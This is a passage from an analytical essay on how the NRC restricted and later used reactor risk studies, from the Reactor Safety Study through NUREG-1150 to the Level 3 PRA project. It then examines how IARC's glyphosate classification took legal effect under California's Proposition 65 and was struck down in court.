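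On the numbers, the Commission accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk values uncritically, in regulation or in public policy. "Uncritically" is a weak restriction, since anyone can claim to have been critical. The instructions to the staff were more specific. In future, the NRC would distribute the study or its summary only with the review group's report and the new policy statement attached, and it would send both documents to everyone known to have received the study. Chilk then set a separate rule for each part of the study that the staff might use:

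| Part | What staff could not do | What staff could do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk results | compare them with other risks without showing the wide uncertainty | make the comparison with the uncertainty shown |
| PRA techniques | estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem without adequate data, and without either quantified uncertainties or a conservative analysis | rank accident sequences or plant features that are similar enough |
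| Event probabilities | use them as the principal basis for any regulatory decision | compare designs or requirements, if they considered the criticisms explicitly |
| Consequence model, which predicts deaths and damage | base licensing decisions about individual sites on it until it had been refined and tested | make relative comparisons, if these were not the primary basis and staff considered the criticisms |

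The rule on overall results also required staff to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience". Before the study, there had been 200 reactor-years of operation without a core melt. If the true frequency were one in 67 per reactor per year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no melt in that time. Experience alone could therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about one in 67. The study's figure was some 300 times lower, and the case for going that much lower depended on event trees and fault trees.

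Most of the remaining instructions called for more and better PRA. Staff were to find out how much the NRC had relied on the study in past and pending decisions. They also had to examine the reviewers' technical objections, the agency's peer review, and the coordination between its researchers and licensing staff. They were to give special attention to the activities the reviewers thought best suited to PRA, including writing new requirements, evaluating new designs and deciding what to inspect. By 30 June, they had to submit detailed procedures for using PRA properly.

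The policy therefore firmly restricted one use of the study and encouraged several others. It allowed the supporting and relative uses that made up most of those in the 1978 survey, as long as staff considered the reviewers' criticisms.

### Whether a ranking survives large errors

The permission to make relative comparisons was the most contested part of the policy. In December, Kenneth Pedersen of the NRC's Office of Policy Evaluation had read out what Lewis told the commissioners when presenting the review. Lewis said he had once agreed with the American Physical Society's study group that the relative probabilities were useful even though the absolute ones were unreliable, but he was moving away from that view. If the estimate for one accident sequence might be wrong by a factor of 100, he did not see how anyone could judge its importance relative to another.

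Earlier in the meeting, Bunch had pointed out that the review itself relied on relative comparisons. It found, among other things, that NRC policy paid too little attention to the study's results on which accidents mattered most, namely small losses of coolant, transients and human errors. Bunch argued that nobody could accept that finding while believing that the study's numbers had no validity at all.

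Two sequences are enough to see what each side had right. Suppose analysts estimate that sequence A damages the core with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year and sequence B with a frequency of 10⁻⁶:

| Error in the estimates | True frequency of A | True frequency of B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | A, by 10 times |
| both 10 times too low | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | A, by 10 times |
| only B too low, by 100 times | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | B, by 10 times |

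As in the earlier pipe-break example, a shared error does not change the ranking, but Lewis's point was that an error in B alone can reverse it. A regulator who trusted the original estimates would then spend money on the smaller danger.

A reversal is possible but not certain. Suppose A is uncertain by a factor of three and B by a factor of 100, with a 5 percent chance that each true value lies above its range and a 5 percent chance that it lies below. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, which is common in PRA, A is still the larger danger with a probability of about 79 percent, so the ranking is informative. However, B's average is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, four times A's average of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, because B has a small chance of being very frequent. A regulator should therefore choose A to fix the sequence that is probably larger, but B to prevent the most accidents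 on average.

The size of the gap between two estimates also matters. If analysts had put B at 10⁻⁹ and underestimated it a hundredfold, B would still be a hundred times less frequent than A. Lewis's argument rules out ranking sequences only when their estimates are closer together than their errors. The review's finding was about broad classes of accident, not individual sequences, and errors in separate sequences partly cancel when analysts add the sequences' frequencies together. Bunch was right that the finding needed the numbers to have some validity, but that did not mean staff could rank every pair of sequences.

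The commissioners argued more about whose view counted than about this. Hendrie refused to let one member's remarks outweigh a report that the whole group had worked on for a year. Bradford pointed out that the other members had been at the table when Lewis spoke, and that only Kouts had expressed any doubt. Saul Levine, who had managed the study, cited a recommendation that allowed the use of PRA to estimate absolute probabilities where the data were adequate. Ahearne answered that the recommendation applied to future uses of the method, not to the numbers already in the study. Gilinsky suggested asking the group what it had meant, but Hendrie doubted that anyone could reconvene it.

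In January 1979 the Commission took a position closer to the staff's than to Lewis's. Its condition that sequences be similar enough helps, since similar sequences tend to share their errors. But the Commission did not specify in its instructions how similar they must be, or how large a gap between them must be for a ranking to be meaningful.

### Three Mile Island

Thomas Murley, who later directed the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". If he is right, the policy discouraged uses that it expressly allowed. His recollection is weak evidence, and the effect had little time to develop before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

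The Three Mile Island accident involved a small loss of coolant made worse by operators' mistakes. The study had put both among the important causes of core melts. A presidential commission under John Kemeny and an NRC group under Mitchell Rogovin investigated the accident, and both recommended more work on accident probabilities. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, Rogovin's group noted that the study had identified similar accident sequences four years earlier, and criticised the NRC for being slow to apply improved methods of risk assessment.

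The Three Mile Island accident fit the study's ranking of accidents better than its estimate of core melt frequency. American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years when the study came out, and some 50 plants operating for another three and a half years would bring the total to nearly 400. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2 percent. The accident therefore made a higher frequency more plausible, though it did not refute the estimate. The investigators still recommended the study's method because they wanted to know which accidents to prevent, and the ranking mattered more for that than the overall melt frequency.

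By 1982, according to Wellock, the NRC's chairman considered probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) important for licensing reviews, new requirements and research priorities. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), similarly found that the NRC had not used PRA widely until after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Rules and reviews that still used the numbers

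After the withdrawal, the NRC adopted emergency planning zones around nuclear plants that were based partly on the study's figures. A joint task force of the NRC and the EPA had proposed the zones in December 1978, in a report known as NUREG-0396. Local authorities would prepare to shelter or evacuate people within about 10 miles of a plant, and to control contaminated food and water within about 50. To choose the distances, the task force considered the accidents that plants are designed to withstand, and used the study's estimates of radioactive releases to calculate how doses fall with distance after a core melt. The Commission endorsed the zones in October 1979 and put them into its regulations in 1980.

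This use relied on the study more heavily than "relative" suggests, because a distance in miles is an absolute quantity. It did not depend much on the study's most criticised number, the frequency of melts, because how far a dangerous dose travels after a melt is a separate question. But it did depend on release estimates and a consequence model that the reviewers had also criticised. Chilk had barred that model as the basis for licensing decisions about individual sites. A general planning distance for all sites falls outside the wording of that restriction, though perhaps not outside the reason for it.

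The study stayed in use longer in environmental impact statements, which the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could hardly defend omitting Class 9 accidents, the most severe, from these statements. In *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, a draft paper for the commissioners, Denton recommended abandoning the classification and assessing the probabilities and consequences of accidents plant by plant, despite the possible conflict with the 1979 policy. He advised against a single generic analysis for all plants, which would have taken a few years and many staff. He wrote that the study as published was inadequate for such an analysis, but that with later improvements it would be the logical starting point.

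In June 1980, the Commission told staff to include severe accidents in the statements. The staff then produced something much like the generic analysis that Denton had advised against. According to GAO, the assessments published before 1984 used the study's estimated releases for its most important accident sequences. Staff updated these estimates once for better data and models, not separately for each plant. Only the analysis of consequences outside the plant used local population, weather and land use, and staff ran it with a computer program first written for the study. NRC officials told GAO that fully plant-specific studies would be more accurate, but that using the study's results was quicker and cheaper.

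By December 1983, the staff had issued 20 statements with such assessments. Updated numbers, not the original ones, were the principal basis of the accident assessment in each statement. The official in charge said that the assessments were there mainly to inform the public, and that none had revealed an unusual feature that might have led the NRC to order changes to a plant. By that account, the practice stayed within Chilk's rules only because the assessments did not affect which plants got a licence. The study's sequences still supplied most of what the statements told people about how dangerous a nearby plant was.

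The NRC also used the study's plants as stand-ins for real ones. Officials were worried about Zion, near Chicago, and Indian Point, near New York City, because so many people lived around them. The NRC's limited assessments indicated that a plant like those in the study would pose significantly more risk at either site than at less populated ones. This is the most defensible kind of relative use, because the comparison assumes the same hypothetical reactor at every site. But it could not show how safe the actual reactors were, and their owners objected on that ground. The owners paid for full PRAs of their own, which also led to safety improvements.

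### The restriction spreads to every PRA

In its 1985 audit, GAO advised the NRC not to use PRA risk estimates as the "sole or primary basis" for regulatory decisions, and the NRC agreed. This advice extended a restriction that Chilk had placed on one flawed study to PRA in general, including newer studies with better data. GAO found that the NRC was already mostly following the advice, using PRA to supplement deterministic analysis.

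Cost-benefit analysis was the exception. To decide whether a safety improvement was worth its cost, NRC staff estimated how much it would reduce overall risk and put a dollar value on the lives and health it would protect. GAO objected that this method used PRA results where they were most uncertain and then added arbitrary dollar values.

According to the owner's probabilistic risk assessment of Big Rock Point, a small plant in Michigan, an extra safety valve would save 33.8 person-rem per year (a unit of total radiation dose across everyone exposed) and cost about $150,000. A testing programme would save 20.2 person-rem per year for $4,000. The NRC accepted the testing programme, with further conditions.

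Testing offered 60 percent of the benefit for less than 3 percent of the cost, and that remains true if the PRA was wrong about both benefits by the same factor. But the NRC also had to decide whether saving the other 13.6 person-rem per year justified spending another $146,000, and that decision depended on the absolute size of the benefit. The extra spending works out at about $10,700 for each person-rem saved per year, or about $1,070 if the PRA had underestimated the benefits tenfold.

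### Policies that kept the method

Anticipated transients without scram, in which a reactor fails to shut down after a common disturbance, had been one of the two principal-basis uses in the 1978 survey. The NRC issued its rule on them in 1984, and its PRA policy statement (Federal Register, 1995) says that PRA methods "were used effectively" in that rulemaking. This is good evidence that the methods were used, but it doesn't show whether the study's core melt figure, which staff had earlier used as a benchmark for the safety objective, still played any part.

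The NRC's 1986 safety goals set an acceptable level of risk from nuclear plants, a question that Rasmussen's team had left to society and that the EPA had pressed the NRC to answer ten years earlier. In the text of the goals, which Dennis Rathbun, the NRC's director of congressional affairs, later sent to a congressman (Rathbun, 1994), the Commission credits the study with an important advance in measuring accident risk but notes that it did not directly address what level of risk was acceptable. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

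The study's table of everyday risks puts the chance of dying in any accident at one in 1,600 per year, and 0.1 percent of that is one in 1.6 million. The table's figure for reactor accidents is one in 5 billion, about 3,000 times lower. If the Commission had trusted that figure, it could have declared the first goal met. Instead it called the numerical objectives "aiming points" and said they could not replace existing regulations, because the methods were still too uncertain and the data had gaps.

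The goals therefore draw on the study's method, and perhaps its comparison of reactors with ordinary dangers, but not on its estimate of reactor risk. They are also more consistent with the original disclaimer than the NRC's 1975 announcements were. The Commission cited the study for what it had measured, took responsibility for the standard, and held public workshops and invited comments before adopting it. Rowe had asked for a regulation or a general environmental statement. The NRC instead issued a policy statement, which binds plant owners less than a regulation would but did make public the NRC's judgement of acceptable risk.

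By 1995 the study itself received little attention. The NRC's policy that year called for more use of PRA wherever methods and data were good enough. Its history of PRA at the agency begins with a few specialised areas, such as aircraft crashes and tornadoes, moves on to Three Mile Island, and calls a later NRC study of five plants a turning point. It mentions neither the Reactor Safety Study nor the 167 uses that staff had described in 1978. Newer PRAs had replaced the old numbers, so the NRC no longer needed them.

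### An exhibit in 2015

The study came up again in a hearing about whether Entergy could renew its operating licences for Indian Point 2 and 3. The first page of the NRC document is stamped as exhibit RIV000147, submitted on 9 June 2015. On its own, this could look as if the NRC was relying on a discredited study 36 years after withdrawing confidence in its overall result.

The exhibit came from Riverkeeper, an environmental group that contested the renewal. The prefix RIV marks the documents on its exhibit list (Riverkeeper, 2015). Joram Hopenfeld, a nuclear engineer who testified for the group, criticised Entergy's calculations of how repeated stress wears out metal parts. His *Supplemental Prefiled Written Testimony* (Hopenfeld, 2015) lists exhibits RIV000145 to RIV000160 among the documents behind his opinions, but does not say there what each one supports. The exhibit is evidence that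 a critic of the plant found the study useful, but not that the NRC did.

The exhibit opens with the study's liability notice, followed directly by the executive summary, without the review group's critique in front. Chilk's order to distribute the study only with the critique attached applied to the NRC's staff, not to Riverkeeper.

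## Later reactor studies with narrower disclaimers

By the time Riverkeeper filed the Reactor Safety Study's summary in 2015, the NRC had sponsored three more major studies of severe accidents and begun a fourth. The last three of the four came after the NRC set its safety goals in 1986. Analysts could then report how far a plant's risk fell below the goals without deciding how much risk people should accept. This made a disclaimer about acceptability less necessary, and the limits on the newest study instead concern particular uses of it.

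### Worst cases, and a study that revised them

Sandia National Laboratories carried out the first study for the NRC in 1982, when the agency was considering rules on where utilities could build reactors. Sandia's analysts placed the same hypothetical reactor at real sites and calculated how the harm from a large release would vary with local weather and population. The worst-case results became public, and for some sites they included tens of thousands of early deaths.

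A worst-case death toll means little without its probability. Suppose a large release has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, and one release in a thousand coincides with the most harmful weather, such as rain falling as the radioactive cloud passes over a city. The worst case then has a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per year. Anyone who quotes only the death toll omits this frequency, much as opponents of nuclear power could when quoting WASH-740 in the 1950s. The purpose of the work was to compare sites, and that comparison depends less on how likely the release is.

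In a presentation on the NRC's latest risk study, agency staff listed the siting study among the past studies they had reviewed when considering how to report accident consequences. Consulting the study on methods doesn't require accepting the death tolls it projected in 1982.

The State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which the NRC published in 2012, simulated selected accidents in detail at Peach Bottom and Surry, the two plants that Rasmussen's team had analysed. The simulated releases were smaller and slower than the large release in the siting study, and the calculated risk of early death was close to zero. But the analysts did not try to add up the risk from every possible accident, so SOARCA gives no total risk for either plant, which limits its use even without a disclaimer.

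SOARCA had not addressed simultaneous meltdowns of two reactors at one site, but NRC staff later used its release estimates to study them. In calculations they labelled informal, staff doubled the releases and found that the health risk less than doubled. They cited this result as minor support for a simplifying assumption in a paper on accidents at sites with several reactors.

### A draft that changed a plant

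NUREG-1150 succeeded the Reactor Safety Study. It covered five plants and estimated how often core damage would occur, how well the containment buildings would hold, how much radioactivity would escape and what harm it would do. The NRC published a first draft for comment in February 1987 and a second in 1989.

The NRC was open about its plans to use NUREG-1150 in regulation. In August 1990, the agency's executive director, James Taylor, sent the commissioners a peer review of the second draft, enclosed in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor 1990). In the review's foreword, the NRC's head of research explained that the agency had commissioned the review because the study would "play a significant role" in carrying out its policy on severe accidents, which made the study's quality critical. The NRC had convened its outside review group for the Reactor Safety Study almost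 two years after publishing the final report, but it had NUREG-1150 reviewed before publishing the final version.

Commonwealth Edison, the owner of the Zion plant near Chicago, had already responded to the second draft by committing to changes that would reduce the frequency of certain accidents NUREG-1150 had identified as important. Taylor told the commissioners that the final version would have to take these changes into account, and they were part of the reason the draft's numbers for Zion had to be revised.

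Herbert Kouts chaired the review committee, and Rasmussen was a member. They wrongly recalled that the NRC had directed its staff to avoid using the Reactor Safety Study "or its methodology". The 1979 instructions expressly allowed staff to use the techniques, and Kouts had served on the group whose criticism led to those instructions. If even he and Rasmussen remembered the restriction as broader than it was, Murley's recollection of a chilling effect becomes more believable. The committee also noted that Sweden and Germany, where the instructions did not apply, had changed the designs of nuclear plants in response to their own risk studies.

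### From five plants to a limit for all of them

NUREG-1150 influenced decisions about plants it had not examined. The NRC's safety goals concern the risk of death, and according to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page, only a Level 3 PRA can estimate that risk. Few owners had one. According to the NRC staff's *Options for Proceeding with Future Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Activities* (2011), the agency used information from NUREG-1150 to justify using two simpler measures instead. Core damage frequency stands in for the goal on cancer deaths. Large early release frequency, which is roughly how often a lot of radioactivity would escape before people nearby could leave, stands in for the goal on prompt deaths.

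A example with made-up numbers shows how the second substitution works. The goal on prompt deaths is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year for an average person near a plant. Suppose a Level 3 PRA shows that such a person would have a 3 percent chance of dying after a large early release. The plant then meets the goal if such releases happen no more often than 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, because 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 6 × 10⁻⁷. Once the regulator adopts 2 × 10⁻⁵ as its limit, an owner has to calculate only the release frequency. Applications no longer include the 3 percent figure, but every decision depends on it. The limit is ten times stricter than the goal requires if the true chance is 0.3 percent, and ten times too loose if it is 30 percent.

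The NRC put numerical limits of this kind into Regulatory Guide 1.174, its guidance on using PRA when an owner wants to change a plant's licence terms. NRC staff wrote that the agency had originally developed and validated these limits with information from NUREG-1150. Using the study for validation went far beyond using its numbers to illustrate a conclusion. But NUREG-1150 dealt mainly with accidents that start inside a single reactor running at power. It covered fires and earthquakes only in part, and only at Surry and Peach Bottom. It left out spent fuel and accidents involving several reactors.

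Those gaps did not make the limits wrong. The guide allows an owner to use a PRA with gaps if the margin between its result and the limit is large enough to cover what is missing. But the staff thought the matter worth checking after two decades and listed it first among the possible uses of a new Level 3 PRA.

### A limit on decisions about one plant

In September 2011, the Commission told its staff to go ahead with the new study, the Level 3 PRA project. The staff modelled a site with two pressurized-water reactors, including their spent fuel pools and dry storage casks, in every operating state and for hazards from pipe breaks to earthquakes. One stated objective was to find insights that would improve regulatory decisions. In 2012, ten years before the NRC published any results, its *Update on Staff Plans to Apply the Full-Scope Site Level 3 PRA* set out how staff planned to apply them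 to the agency's regulatory framework.

The first results came in April 2022, when Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues (2022) reported in *Overview of Reactor, At-Power, Level 1, 2, and 3 PRAs* that the plant had a substantial margin to the safety goals for internal accidents and floods. The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 5)* (2025), a notice about later volumes, reports the same for internal accidents during shutdown. It adds that the margins are noticeably smaller for core damage and large early releases. That pattern would make sense if the limits on these two measures, which stand in for the safety goals, are stricter than the goals require.

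The disclaimer changed while the project was under way. The NRC (2022) attached one version to the volume that describes the site and the approach. Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, used another:

| | April 2022 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the reports to assess the plant's risk | "not appropriate" | no restriction |
| Regulatory decisions about the plant | the reports "will not be the basis" for any | the reports "will not be the sole basis" for any |

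The reasons are the same in both versions. The owner volunteered the information, it describes the plant as it was in 2012, and NRC staff altered it to fit their own assumptions and methods. Wood and colleagues do not explain why the same reasons now lead to a weaker limit.

The older wording was hard to reconcile with what the agency told the public. In a 2022 press release on the first results, the NRC said that the possible effects of an accident on the public "fall well below" its safety goals, given the site's design and location. The disclaimer had called this kind of assessment of the plant's risk inappropriate. Few readers of a press release would distinguish the plant in the model from the one in operation, though the agency could reply that it meant only the modeled plant. The 2025 wording drops the stricter rule, which removes the conflict.

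Both versions restrict decisions only about the reference plant, the one whose data went into the model. The restriction makes more sense as reassurance to the plant's owner, who had volunteered the data and would not want the study used against its own licence, than as a caution about accuracy. A model of one plant as it was in 2012 must describe other plants even less well. For other American plants, the NRC states that the estimates "would provide useful qualitative risk insights" after adjustment for design and site. Michael Powell, who chaired a group of pressurized-water reactor owners, had asked about an identical sentence three years earlier. In *PWROG Comments on U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*, Powell (2022) asked whether the NRC had a process for making the adjustment or meant only that one was possible in theory. The 2025 notice repeats the sentence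 and describes no process.

### What the industry took from the results

The owners thought that parts of the study made reactors look too dangerous. Powell's letter includes a rough check of one type of accident, in which the plant loses power from the grid, the core melts and pressure slowly breaks the containment building:

| Step | Probability or frequency | Running total per year |
|---|---|---|
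| the grid fails | 10⁻² per year | 10⁻² |
| both sets of emergency generators fail | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| portable backup equipment fails, and the core melts | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| nobody restores grid power within 24 hours | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ |

The containment would take about 48 hours to fail, so restoring power within a day should leave time to save it. Powell noted that the draft's frequency for such releases appeared to be several orders of magnitude higher, even though it combined many similar accidents, and asked staff to explain the difference or remove the excess. The check is useful, but its last step assumes that whatever disabled the generators and backup equipment did not also delay repair of the grid, and a severe storm could do all three.

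The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, made a broader complaint. In *Industry Comments on Draft Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project Report*, Anderson (2022) listed simplifications that made it unclear whether the estimates of releases and health effects were realistic. For example, the NRC had given no credit for restoring power after core damage and had chosen pessimistic releases. Anderson wrote that the PRA would not meet the industry's own standard and asked the NRC to reconsider whether to continue. But in the same letter Anderson welcomed the finding of a significant margin to the safety goals and wrote that regulators must take account of the portable backup equipment, whose benefit the study had shown.

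This is partly defensible, although it looks like picking the convenient results. If every simplification exaggerates the risk and the estimate is still far below the goals, the plant's actual risk is at least as far below them. The argument fails if some simplifications understate the risk. Anderson's list also includes the lack of an analysis of how the containment would break and of how radioactive material changes chemically after its release, and neither omission obviously makes the estimate too high.

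By 2026 the association had become much more positive. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Anderson (2026) wrote that the project confirmed SOARCA and showed very large safety margins across "the operating fleet". Anderson called the results "an important technical basis" for modernizing the NRC's rules under Executive Order 14300 and the ADVANCE Act, but insisted that the project gave no basis for requiring existing plants to do their own full Level 3 PRAs.

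The study cannot support the claim about the fleet, because it modelled only one site and the NRC had warned that margins vary with design and location. In 2022 Anderson recommended that any reference to the study clearly state its assumptions and limitations. The 2026 letter does not mention them.

Powell's most consequential question was whether similar results at other plants could help justify relaxing the limits on core damage and early releases, such as the core damage limit of 10⁻⁴ per year in Regulatory Guide 1.174. A looser limit could still meet the goals on deaths if a release would kill fewer people than NUREG-1150 suggested. But a core melt that kills nobody, as at Three Mile Island, can destroy a reactor and frighten a region. Loosening the core damage limit would also weaken one of the several layers of protection that the NRC relies on in case its estimates are wrong.

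### The uses the NRC planned

The staff completed the project with a summary volume, which the NRC issued for comment in May 2026 after 21 earlier drafts. The NRC's notice announcing the volume, *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026), states that the summary identifies existing and potential uses, and that insights from the work "have supported regulatory decision-making in several areas". It does not name the areas or say how much weight the insights carried.

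In one well-documented use, Humberstone, Compton and colleagues, from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory, used the project's results to study whether the Licensing Modernization Project could work for operating reactors. The Licensing Modernization Project is an industry method for deciding which accidents a reactor's licence must address, and the NRC had endorsed it in 2020 with advanced reactors in mind. The study was research and did not change any licence.

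The potential uses go back to 2011, when NRC staff drew up seven for future Level 3 PRAs in general. Four of them fit a single kind of use, or hardly affect decisions at all. The other three depend on what the results turn out to be:

| Potential use | Kind of use |
|---|---|
| Check that the NRC's current use of PRA is sound, including its limits on core damage and early releases | supporting, if the limits pass the check |
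| Verify or revise requirements and guidance | supporting to verify, possibly principal-basis to revise |
| Provide a technical basis for rules on spent fuel, siting and emergency planning, and focus inspections | supporting or principal-basis for the rules, relative for inspections |
| Develop and test PRA methods and standards | method |
| Rank safety issues and research programmes | relative |
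| Train staff, keep knowledge in the agency and explain risk to the public | mostly no regulatory decision |
| Prepare for the licensing of new and advanced reactors | mostly method |

In 2025, Wood and colleagues grouped the project's potential uses into four categories, with advanced reactors named separately: better grounds for using risk information, better PRA practice, safety and regulatory improvements, and staff knowledge. Better PRA practice and staff knowledge are the easiest to reconcile with any disclaimer. Safety and regulatory improvements could lead to new requirements, and the staff would then have to decide how much weight to give a model of a 2012 plant.

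For advanced reactors, the method matters far more than the project's numbers. Owners who use the Licensing Modernization Project must carry out a Level 3 PRA of their own reactor design. The NRC's 2011 paper describes a similar scheme. The analyst plots the frequency and radiation dose of every accident against a curve that allows larger doses only from rarer accidents, and the design must withstand the accidents that come close to the curve. Wood and colleagues expect that some applicants "may rely heavily" on such results to establish their licence requirements. In 1985 the NRC agreed with GAO that PRA estimates should not be the primary basis for a decision. The new approach is at least in tension with that principle, although the estimates would come from each applicant's own PRA.

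### What "not the sole basis" excludes

A disclaimer against using a PRA as the sole basis for a decision rules out very little that the NRC would otherwise do, because a decision that follows the agency's own practices never uses a PRA as its only basis. *The Structure and Evolution of Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Risk-Informed Regulation* (2011), written by NRC staff, describes four steps for using a PRA in a decision: identifying the results needed, building a model that can produce them, comparing the results with the agency's criteria, and documenting the comparison and how confident staff are in it. In the third step, staff must also judge how realistic the results are and what the main uncertainties could change. Since 1995 the NRC's policy has been to use PRA alongside its deterministic rules.

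Suppose the reference plant's owner asks for permission to keep an emergency generator out of service for longer repairs. NRC staff take the core damage frequency from the Level 3 model, find that the change would raise it only slightly, check that the plant still meets the rules on backup power, and approve the request. The study may have been decisive, since meeting those rules would not by itself show that the longer repairs were safe. But it was not the sole basis for the decision, because staff also checked the rules. The decision would probably have violated the 2022 wording, and it would also have violated a ban on using the study as the principal basis.

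An older requirement may restrict the staff more than the disclaimer does. When a PRA supports a regulatory decision, NRC staff are supposed to assess each significant source of risk with a model that follows a standard they have endorsed. If Anderson was right that the Level 3 PRA does not meet the industry standard, the staff would have trouble using it to justify the generator decision, even if the foreword allows it.

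A larger gap is that the disclaimer covers only decisions "specific to the reference plant". The NRC could therefore base a new core damage limit for every American reactor on this study alone without violating the disclaimer.

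## How statutes and courts give legal effect to health hazard findings

In the reactor cases, the NRC usually decided for itself whether to use a study, so a disclaimer could influence the decision. In health law, findings can take legal effect in two ways even if the regulator would not choose to use them. A legislature can impose a duty that applies when another body makes a particular finding, regardless of any disclaimer about policy use. A judge can also treat a study as evidence that a chemical is dangerous and order an agency to regulate it after the agency has refused.

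### From a cancer classification to a warning label

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether chemicals and other agents cause cancer. They put an agent in Group 1 if it is carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A if it probably is and Group 2B if it possibly is. The groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 even though smoking kills far more people. IARC calls this work identifying hazards, which are agents that can cause cancer under some circumstances. A risk estimate would also have to include how much of the agent people take in and how many cancers result.

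IARC publishes the results in monographs that share a preamble. In the version that applied in 2015, IARC (2006) made no recommendation on regulation or legislation, which it called the responsibility of governments and other international organizations. In the same paragraph, it wrote that authorities use the monographs to assess risks and decide on preventive measures. In an earlier preamble, IARC had included almost the same disclaimer but described this use only as a possibility, writing that the monographs "may assist" authorities with such work.

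The preamble's second limit is that IARC's evaluations are "only one part of the body of information" on which authorities may base public health decisions. Any law that makes the classification decisive by itself is hard to reconcile with this limit, even though it is consistent with the first, which leaves legislation to governments.

In March 2015 an IARC working group put glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, in Group 2A. It found limited evidence from studies of people, mainly for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence from animal experiments.

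Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires the state to list chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer. The list must include substances that IARC lists as human or animal carcinogens, because the law incorporates a section of the state's Labor Code that refers to them. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment therefore adds these substances without judging the evidence again. It added glyphosate in 2017 (Inside Class Actions, *Citing First Amendment Issues, Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement*, 2023). Starting twelve months after a chemical is listed, businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to it.

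The law makes some allowance for dose. A business does not have to warn about an exposure that poses no significant risk, which California defines as no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. For glyphosate, the state set the corresponding intake at 1,100 micrograms a day. Someone who eats 200 grams a day of a food containing 0.5 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram takes in 100 micrograms, one eleventh of that limit. But the seller has to prove that the exemption applies, and private citizens can sue for penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A seller might therefore print a warning to avoid a lawsuit even when exposure is far below the limit.

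Monsanto, which made Roundup, argued in state court that California had handed legislative power to IARC, a foreign body. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2018, reasoning that the voters and legislature had made the policy choice and left IARC only the technical fact-finding. On that view, California respected IARC's separation of scientific findings from policy decisions. However, the state listed glyphosate solely on the basis of IARC's classification, and nobody in the state government weighed that classification against other evidence first.

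In 2012 a state appeals court limited the mechanism by holding that a Group 2B classification is not enough by itself, because a chemical that possibly causes cancer is not "known" to cause it. This limit came from the wording of the statute, and the preamble's disclaimer would not have created it.

### Why the glyphosate warning failed

A coalition of farmers, food processors and herbicide sellers sued to stop California from enforcing the warning, according to Sidley's *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2023). They argued that forcing them to make a statement they believed false violated their right to free speech. A federal trial court agreed in 2020 and issued a permanent injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld it two to one in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023).

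American law lets governments require sellers to make disclosures about their products if the disclosures are purely factual and uncontroversial. The majority held that the glyphosate warning did not qualify. The EPA and several foreign regulators had concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, so IARC was nearly alone in disagreeing. The Washington Legal Foundation's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) quotes the judges as saying that the warning would have made businesses convey a "controversial, fiercely contested message".

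California then had to meet a stricter test by showing that the warning directly advanced its interest in protecting health. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the majority as saying that warning people of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" does not directly advance that interest. The state also had less burdensome ways to spread its message than compelling sellers to carry it.

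Glyphosate was listed without a regulator's judgement, but the lack of one helped defeat the warning. This is similar to the distinction IARC drew in its preamble between identifying a hazard and deciding what to do about it. But the majority based its distinction on the First Amendment, so the result would probably have been the same if the preamble had contained no disclaimer. The injunction left glyphosate on the list and did not change the listing mechanism. A seller could not make the same argument about a substance on which regulators broadly agree with IARC, such as asbestos.

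The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group that had filed a brief on the winning side, blames IARC for "corrosive downstream impacts on regulation and litigation". It objects that IARC overstates carcinogenic hazards and classifies hazards rather than risks. The second objection is more a criticism of laws like Proposition 65 than of IARC. Whether a substance can cause cancer is a legitimate scientific question, and the drafters of the ballot initiative could have required a risk estimate before anyone had to give a warning. Instead, they made dose part of an exemption that each seller has to prove.

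### A federal list with duties attached

The US government publishes a similar list, the Report on Carcinogens. In 1978, Congress ordered the health secretary to publish it, and the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal research programme, prepares it. According to the report's introduction, a listing identifies a potential hazard but does not establish what exposure would endanger people in daily life.

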